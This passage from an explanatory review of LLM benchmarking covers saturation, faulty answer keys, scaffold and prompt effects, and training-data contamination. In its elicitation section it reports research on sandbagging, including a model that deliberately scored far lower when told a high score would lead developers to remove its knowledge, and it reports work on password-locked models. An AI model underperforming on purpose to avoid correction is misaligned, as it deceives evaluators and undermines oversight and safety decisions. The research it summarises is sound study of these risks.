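That count depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 400 items and the fifth best scores 88%. The study's formula treats the 400 items as 20 and gives an index of 0.84. With the full 400, the index would be 0.03, which counts as low. When the researchers used the full number for every benchmark, only 18% of the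 benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how close the top scores are to the maximum. Five models tied at 40% would get the same index as five tied at 95%, so some of the 29 may have stalled well below the maximum.

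Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks had lower indexes, partly because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores.

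Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to saturate more slowly than others of similar age.

The study also found that benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. This is plausible, because models can become good enough to solve items they have never seen. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data, so the study could easily have missed an effect of secrecy. If secrecy cut the rate of saturation from a half to a quarter, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall only from two to one.

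If a benchmark is a valid test of a task, saturation, where the best models score near 100%, may mean that those models have mastered the task. But a score of 100% is realistic only if the answer key is right.

### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. Weaker models lose less, because some of their mistakes match the wrong keys.

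The effect is easy to calculate for items with two options. If a share e of the keys is wrong and a model picks the truly correct option with probability p on every item, its expected score is:

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that guesses still scores 50%, so the errors reduce the range between them from 50 points to 40. A model can score above 90% only by matching some of the wrong keys, by luck or because it has learned the benchmark's mistakes. Faulty tests in coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified similarly lower the ceiling by rejecting solutions that work.

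#### How item audits find them

Stronger models match the answer key more often than weaker ones on a sound item, but tend to match it less often if the key is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this pattern to search for errors in seven benchmarks, with results from 114 models on about 21,000 items. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science.

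They gave each item a response curve with its own floor c, ceiling d and steepness a:

P(match the key) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

They first estimated the models' abilities from items that behaved normally. Keeping those abilities fixed, they fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1, so that the curve rises with ability, and once with it forced to 0, so that it falls. If the falling curve fits the results better, the method flags the item.

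The audit flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyze. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. That 3% is roughly 550 items, so the audit found only a little over half of the bad ones.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, and 91.5% of the top 200 items had wrong keys.

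The problem was far worse in some benchmarks than others. The method flagged under 1% of the school and competition mathematics questions, but 32% of the items in one part of RM-Bench, which tests whether models can recognize the better of two responses. By inspecting flagged items, Land and Bikel found three common causes:

- **Rules for building items.** Some benchmarks label a response as better because of how the designers produced it. RM-Bench often pairs a very short correct response with a detailed one that contains a deliberate error, and the short one may not be better overall.
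- **Copied errors.** Mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappeared in later benchmarks that reused their questions.
- **No single best answer.** Some items have duplicate options or two equally good responses.

One weakness of these audits is their reliance on models' judgments. Checking 21,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to decide which keys were wrong, based on the judgments of several strong models. Those models may share the mistakes of the models whose disagreement triggered the flags. Strong models may also all choose the same plausible wrong option on a hard question, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review. Deleting them automatically would remove some of the hardest valid questions and raise the scores of the models that got them wrong.

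Wrong answer keys can help expose models that have learned a benchmark's answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to judge responses, agreed with the suspect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the same data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

### Estimating capability after saturation

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually write harder items, which takes time and money. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests another approach, which is to examine the transcripts of the models' solutions. Two models may both solve an item but in different ways, and those differences might show which model is more capable.

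The researchers recreated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they took the three strongest models from the previous half-year and treated every item that all three had solved as saturated. They used the remaining, harder items to measure the new models' abilities. The task was to predict those abilities from transcripts of correct solutions to the saturated items.

In the most successful method, a language model read two correct solutions to the same item and judged which came from the more capable model, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. The researchers first had it compare solutions from older models of known ability, to learn how its preferences related to real differences in ability. They then used its comparisons between old and new models to estimate the new models' abilities.

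They tested this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The paper describes this as a 5.3-fold reduction. Without squaring, the typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale. The baseline is also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than old ones. Adding the usual half-year's improvement to the older models' average would probably have beaten it too.

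Other ways of using the transcripts worked less well. The researchers tried having the judge score one solution at a time from 1 to 10, and they tried predicting ability from features such as length and the number of hedging phrases. Neither method was reliably better than the baseline across all four subjects.

| Subject | Baseline's squared error | Squared error when comparing pairs | Error relative to the baseline when every model had solved the items |
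|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The last column shows the most important test of whether the method works after saturation. The benchmark wasn't fully saturated in the main experiment, because weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" items. When the researchers kept only items that every old and new model had solved, the method's overall advantage shrank from about fivefold to twofold. It did worse than the baseline in science but still cut the error by about four fifths in coding.

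The approach also failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. Hiding the reasoning from the judges cut the squared error by about half, but the error was still far higher than for other models released at the time. The method is therefore risky for safety decisions, where it matters most to detect sudden jumps in ability.

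Companies often hide their models' reasoning, which could be another obstacle. But in coding, the method needed only the models' visible messages and actions to beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

An example in the paper suggests that the judge may favor answers that show a derivation. Two models correctly answered the same physics question, one by recalling a standard result and the other by deriving it. The judge preferred the derivation both times and praised its rigor, but missed a mathematical mistake in it. The model that wrote the derivation was the stronger of the two. But a developer could train a weaker model to write out derivations too, and a judge with this preference would then overrate it.

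## How much of the score comes from the test's format and setup?

Two evaluators can give the same model the same items and report different scores because they set up the test differently. Some setup choices change a score by a point or two, while others have changed it by most of the scale's range.

### Answer format and guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model can pick up marks on questions it can't answer. Suppose it knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its expected score s is:

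s = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (s − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

A score of 70% on four-option questions is consistent with a model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, since (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. With ten options, the same score is consistent with solving 67%. This correction for guessing doesn't change the ranking of models that took the same test. It increases the gaps between their scores and the standard errors by the same proportion, which is a third for four-option questions.

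The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If the model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know, its guesses succeed half the time, and a score of 70% means it knows only 40% of the answers. Guesses can also do worse than chance, because people who write exam questions choose wrong options that look right. If the model's guesses succeed only 10% of the time, a score of 70% means it knows 67% of the answers. The score alone doesn't show which case applies, so some item response models estimate a guessing rate for each item instead of assuming 1/m.

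The options in a multiple-choice test can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the options without the questions, and it still scored well above chance on several popular benchmarks (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but the evaluator then needs a reliable way to recognize a correct answer.

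### Wording, option order and answer extraction

Early language models were very sensitive to the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same few solved examples in different orders before asking it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy ranged from 54% to 93%. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only details such as spacing and punctuation. The largest difference they found was 76 points, for one model, but scores on most tasks changed far less.

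The order of the options affects the score if a model favors one position when it is unsure. A model that knows 60% of the answers and picks option A on the rest would score 100% if the right answer is always A, 60% if it never is, and about 70% if the evaluator shuffles the four options. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports gaps of 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders. A single random shuffle changes the score much less, but gaps this large mean that many of the correct answers depended on the order of the options.

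Newer results suggest that part of the variation in scores between prompts comes from the marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Flaw or Artifact?*) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on the same benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from rigid marking programs that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied less and the ranking of the models was more stable.

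A marking program that fails to find some of a model's answers lowers the model's score. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the program misses the answer in one response out of ten, the score falls to 72%. A similar problem can arise in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, where a program has to find the model's next move in its response. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says it changed its default prompt to make clear that the last action the model mentions is the one that counts. Without that wording, a model might name its move first, then discuss alternatives and end up playing one of them.

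Published benchmark records are sometimes wrong. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) checked 41 published runs of SWE-bench Verified that had both an overall score and task-by-task results, and found two where the score didn't match the results. One was a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%, but its results file marked every task as unsolved.

### All-or-nothing marking and sudden jumps

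Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
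| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a long task is marked correct only when every step is right, a series of models that improved steadily from 50% to 99% accuracy per step would seem to have no ability for the first half of that progress and then to acquire it quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument against reports that some abilities "emerge" abruptly as models grow. More than 92% of the reported cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, came from two marking rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

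One reply is that the jump is real for anyone who uses the answers, since a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant and a program that is 95% correct may not run. Another reply comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, even with gradual marking rules, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then rose.

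The marking rule can create a jump in scores, but it doesn't explain every jump. An evaluator who wants to forecast progress should also record partial success, because a model that gets each step right 50% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time can both score near zero on an all-or-nothing test.

Scores that give partial credit can also be misread. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player takes on a level compared with the median for people who completed it. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%. A model with the same score may therefore have finished well over half of the levels, but used more actions than the human median.

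### Attempts and reasoning budget

If a model solves an item 30% of the time, its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.2%. The chance of at least one success is relevant when a user can easily check the answers and keep a good one, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. For an agent that handles payments unsupervised, the chance of succeeding every time is closer to what matters.

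Rerunning only the games that went badly also raises a score. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on each game, so its average is 80. If an evaluator reruns every game below 80 and keeps the higher score, the reported average will be 90. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, but their second run also used a stronger model or more reasoning. They disclosed the rule, but some people who quote the headline score will leave it out.

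A model that can reason for longer before answering usually scores higher. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported two scores for an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles: 75.7% within the usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The total gain was about 0.8 logits, an average of 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computing. Scores are hard to compare without knowing each model's computing budget, particularly when companies define "high" effort differently.

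### How much belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

For agents, the evaluator also has to choose a scaffold. Coding leaderboards usually rank each combination of model and scaffold by its overall score. To separate the two, Bulut wrote the log-odds that a run solves a task as a sum:

log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

The pair effect is the part of the score that the average contributions of the model and the scaffold don't account for. It is positive if a scaffold suits one model unusually well. Bulut estimated how much each effect varies across runs, then divided the total variance among the effects.

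The analysis used 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks and usually five attempts at each. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a company tests one model in one in-house scaffold, a high score can't show how much came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the runs where every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models.

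| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because so few of its models and scaffolds overlap. The second is more reliable but imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. Terminal-Bench has much more overlap, and its figures barely changed when Bulut varied the method.

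A 14% share of the variance can reflect a meaningful difference in performance, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the 35 overlapping runs, the standard deviation was about 2.3 logits for models and 0.9 for scaffolds. Moving from an average scaffold to one that is a standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to 72%.

The shares also depend on which models are on the leaderboard. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved greatly over that period, so the model accounts for most of the variation. The best current models differ much less from one another, which matters to someone choosing among them. If their standard deviation were 0.5 logits and the other two effects stayed the same, the scaffold's share would rise from 14% to 60%.

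#### Does the best scaffold depend on the model?

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reported that model and scaffold abilities simply add up, but *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that they don't. For nine combinations of two models and two scaffolds, Liu and colleagues tested whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. The gap differed significantly in six combinations, and in two of those the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for the other.

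Bulut's results explain most of the disagreement. The pair effect is clear but small compared with the differences between models. With 500 tasks, a test can detect small departures from simple addition, so finding six significant ones doesn't mean addition is a bad approximation. Still, some departures would matter to a buyer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

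Bulut could predict the score of an untested combination of model and scaffold if each had appeared in other runs, with errors of about 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Averaging the scores from the same model's other runs did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold added little.

These effects may not be causal, because teams choose models and scaffolds together and tune one to the other. The pair effect also includes chance and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold. The results also don't show whether a scaffold that helps with coding would help with other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that when a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, the data can't show whether it is good in general or just suits that benchmark.

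### Two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds have made a far larger difference on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's standard scaffold. OpenAI found from the transcripts that the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The scaffold kept past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

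OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments it writes). Zeng and colleagues then got 95.4% from the same model, including their reruns. Their scaffold has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

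| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard scaffold | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old material summarized | 38.3% |
| Scaffold that builds and tests a program of the game | 95.4% |

Tools account for part of the last step. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, wrote its own maze solvers and planners for individual games when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no code interpreter. Tools can also help a much smaller model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.6% on a competition leaderboard with a compressed open-weight model that ran on one graphics card. Frieder credits a combination of many choices, including extra training in one of the submissions, so the scaffold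 doesn't explain the whole result.

Scaffolds matter much more here than on the coding leaderboards, probably because teams that enter those leaderboards pick scaffolds to get a high score, and nearly all of those scaffolds let the agent remember its work. ARC Prize, by contrast, deliberately made its standard scaffold minimal.

ARC Prize now reports two scores for such models. In the standard scaffold, the model has to decide what to write in its notes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the model keeps its reasoning and the provider's software condenses long histories. These are GPT-6 Astra's results from September on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

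| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard scaffold, changing the reasoning budget moves the score by up to 45 points, and a little reasoning gives a lower score than none, but with the adapter the budget hardly matters. The effect of one setting can therefore depend on another, and an evaluator who varies them one at a time may miss this.

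OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own standard scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the unpublished games also came from that scaffold, so the like-for-like gain is 55 points, which is still remarkable for two months. Comparing the 7.8% with the 99.9% gives a gain of 92 points, but that includes the effect of changing the scaffold.

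#### Which score answers which question?

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard scaffold, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The choice of scaffold even changes which model comes first:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

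Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the scaffolds. The other two models' figures there match their adapter scores, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too. The lead in that column is small, and all three models are close to the maximum.

The 100% score is better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can work out unfamiliar games efficiently. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, reliable success in one setup is enough as long as the setup doesn't supply the solution, and letting a model keep its own reasoning doesn't supply it. The 70.3% score shows how well the model plays through the same interface as its competitors, when it has to choose what to write down. The 100% is more relevant to a company that plans to use the model through OpenAI's products, but a researcher comparing models from different providers may prefer the 70.3%, which also leaves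 room to measure further progress.

A comparison can favor some models even when all of them use the same scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a scaffold that deletes this reasoning lowers their scores more than those of a model that happens to write good notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, but not scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons unequal, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

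### Low scores from capable models

GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% is an example of weak elicitation, meaning the evaluator's setup failed to bring out what the model could do. OpenAI could not have known this from the score alone. It became suspicious because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, and it found the cause by reading transcripts. An outside evaluator who knew less about how the model was trained might well have concluded that the model was bad at learning new games.

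Weak elicitation is most dangerous in safety tests, where developers may release a model because it scored low. Evaluators can reduce the risk by trying several scaffolds and larger budgets, and by giving the model a little training on the task. If this training raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already, although the evaluator has to rule out that it learned the skill from the training examples.

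A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and documents describing the consequences of its score. It got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they said a high score would lead developers to remove its mathematical knowledge. The researchers set up this conflict deliberately, so the result shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about sandbagging but doesn't measure it.

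More attempts and better prompts may not reveal the full ability of a model that is avoiding the right answer, but training sometimes does. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations without the password was often enough to bring back the full ability. But these models failed without the password because researchers had trained them to, and the ability of a model that worked out for itself when to fail might be harder to bring out.

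## How far does earlier exposure to the test raise the score?

Training data that contains the test, or something close to it, can make a weak model look capable. Developers can also raise a score without changing the model, by choosing which results to publish. A poor setup can lower a capable model's score.

| What happened | How it raises the score | Where the gain carries over |
|---|---|---|
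| The training data contains exact copies of the items | The model repeats memorized answers | Almost nowhere, and rewording the items may be enough to remove it |
| The training data contains items with the same meaning | The model learns how this benchmark's items work | To new items from the same benchmark, but usually not to related benchmarks |
| The model has practiced the same kind of task | The model learns the format and perhaps the skill | To other tests and real tasks of that kind |
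| The developer reports only the good results | Luck and flattering comparisons go into the published figure | Nowhere |

Contamination includes training on copies of the test questions or on equivalent questions. Practice on similar kinds of tasks is legitimate, but it makes models hard to compare if some have had more of it than others.

### Exact copies in the training data

The cleanest way to measure how much a leak raises scores is to add test problems to a model's training data deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as low as models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

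The models that had seen the test hadn't learned any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, these models' accuracy fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

Randomness in word choice also easily disrupted memorized solutions. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can throw a model off the memorized text, and a longer solution has more places for that to happen. If each word fragment has a 99% chance of matching the memorized text, a model will reproduce a solution of 100 fragments without error 37% of the time, and one of 400 fragments only 2% of the time.

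Multiple-choice tests don't have this protection, because the model only has to prefer the right option. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven such benchmarks into the training data, and just four copies made a large difference:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on questions never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
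|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

#### Leaks can fade

The models in that table trained on about 20 tokens for each parameter (an adjustable number inside a model). This ratio, known as the Chinchilla rule, once described the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers now train on far more tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B, for example, reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

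Longer training on new text weakens the effect of a leak. In Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, 12 copies of a question added 18 points when the model was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early and then trained on clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage.

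The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After the researchers resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining time, 87% of the gain disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on forgetting and also found that the effect faded. The effect remained statistically significant for questions with 144 copies, though this may reflect differences between the groups of questions.

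Forgetting depends on training with new text. When Bordt and colleagues made a model cycle through the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Memorization was also strongest when the copies of a question were spread evenly through training. Copies of a benchmark that many websites reproduce would probably be spread this way, so their effect may last longer than that of a single early leak.

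#### Dose, model size and timing

*The Contamination Paradox* explains why the same leaked test can raise one model's score a lot and another's hardly at all. A model memorizes a test if it has enough parameters to do so and if memorizing the test would reduce its overall training loss enough. The size of that reduction depends on the test's share of the training text.

The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test set made up 2% of its training text. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up less than 0.001%, and reaching 2% would take more than 200,000 copies. Larger models memorize from less exposure, so the threshold for a frontier model is surely lower than 2%, but nobody has measured it at that scale.

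A leak can also affect a model's predictions without affecting its score. Schaeffer and colleagues described the training loss on the MATH test set with the formula

L = E + C₀ × C^−α

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, C₀ and α are constants fitted to the results, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For clean training text, the estimate of E was 3.6. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models had a loss below 3.6, which by this formula no amount of clean training could achieve. Yet their accuracy on the problems was close to zero. A model may therefore recognize the text of a test without being able to answer it, and evidence that a benchmark was in the training data doesn't by itself show that the score is too high.

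Later training can overwrite what a model memorized from a leaked test, unless the leak happens in the last stage of training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, the models with little contamination got better at predicting the test solutions, while the heavily contaminated ones got worse. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* reports that training a new model on a contaminated model's outputs, called distillation, also removes most of the advantage gained from the leak.

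### Items with the same meaning

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. This misses problems that someone has rewritten with different names or in another programming language. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such equivalents semantic duplicates. They searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates.

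The researchers converted every example in the model's post-training data, which is used in the later stages of training, into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. They then had a language model judge whether the examples closest to each benchmark item were equivalent to it. This check was needed because close examples aren't always equivalent. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, only 40% of the closest 0.1% of examples were.

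The rates differed greatly between benchmarks. The data contained equivalents of every item in MBPP's test set and of 76% of the items in a test set from Codeforces, a programming competition site. It also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but no equivalents of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Easy Python exercises like MBPP's are probably common in training data because many people have written the same ones.

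#### What training on equivalents does

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the table shows the type of equivalent that most raised the score on the seen half.

| Benchmark | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
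| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Equivalents | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Equivalents | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

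On MuSR, the model improved by about 22 points both on puzzles it had seen and on puzzles it hadn't, so memorizing the answers can't fully explain the gain. But it didn't improve on True Detective, another set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the model got better at the benchmark without improving in the wider capability.

The other two benchmarks fit this description less well. Equivalents barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one combination of changes to the puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, equivalents raised the score on HumanEval, the related benchmark, by almost 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in basic programming. Both benchmarks were already in Olmo 3's training data, so their "unseen" halves weren't entirely new to the model.

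Even for MuSR, the evidence against wider improvement is weak. Olmo 3 scores near chance on True Detective, and a test that is far too hard for a model can't show a modest gain. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using related benchmarks on which the model scores well above chance.

The experiments rule out the explanation that any training on the same topic would have raised the scores. Fine-tuning on examples whose embeddings were similar to those of the test questions, but which weren't equivalent to them, left MuSR and MBPP scores almost unchanged and lowered the ZebraLogic score from 36.9% to 22.9%.

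#### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on equivalents exaggerates what happens in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given MBPP item. They applied that rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary training examples and replacing 500 of them with four equivalents of each of 125 puzzles. After ten passes through the data, three models had gained this much over the same models trained on clean data:

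| Model | Equivalents, seen items | Equivalents, unseen items | Exact copies, unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | 11.7 points |

More than half of Olmo's 11.4 points come from a drop in the clean model's accuracy on the unseen items, from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The difference in the last row, which was already 12.6 points after five passes, is more convincing.

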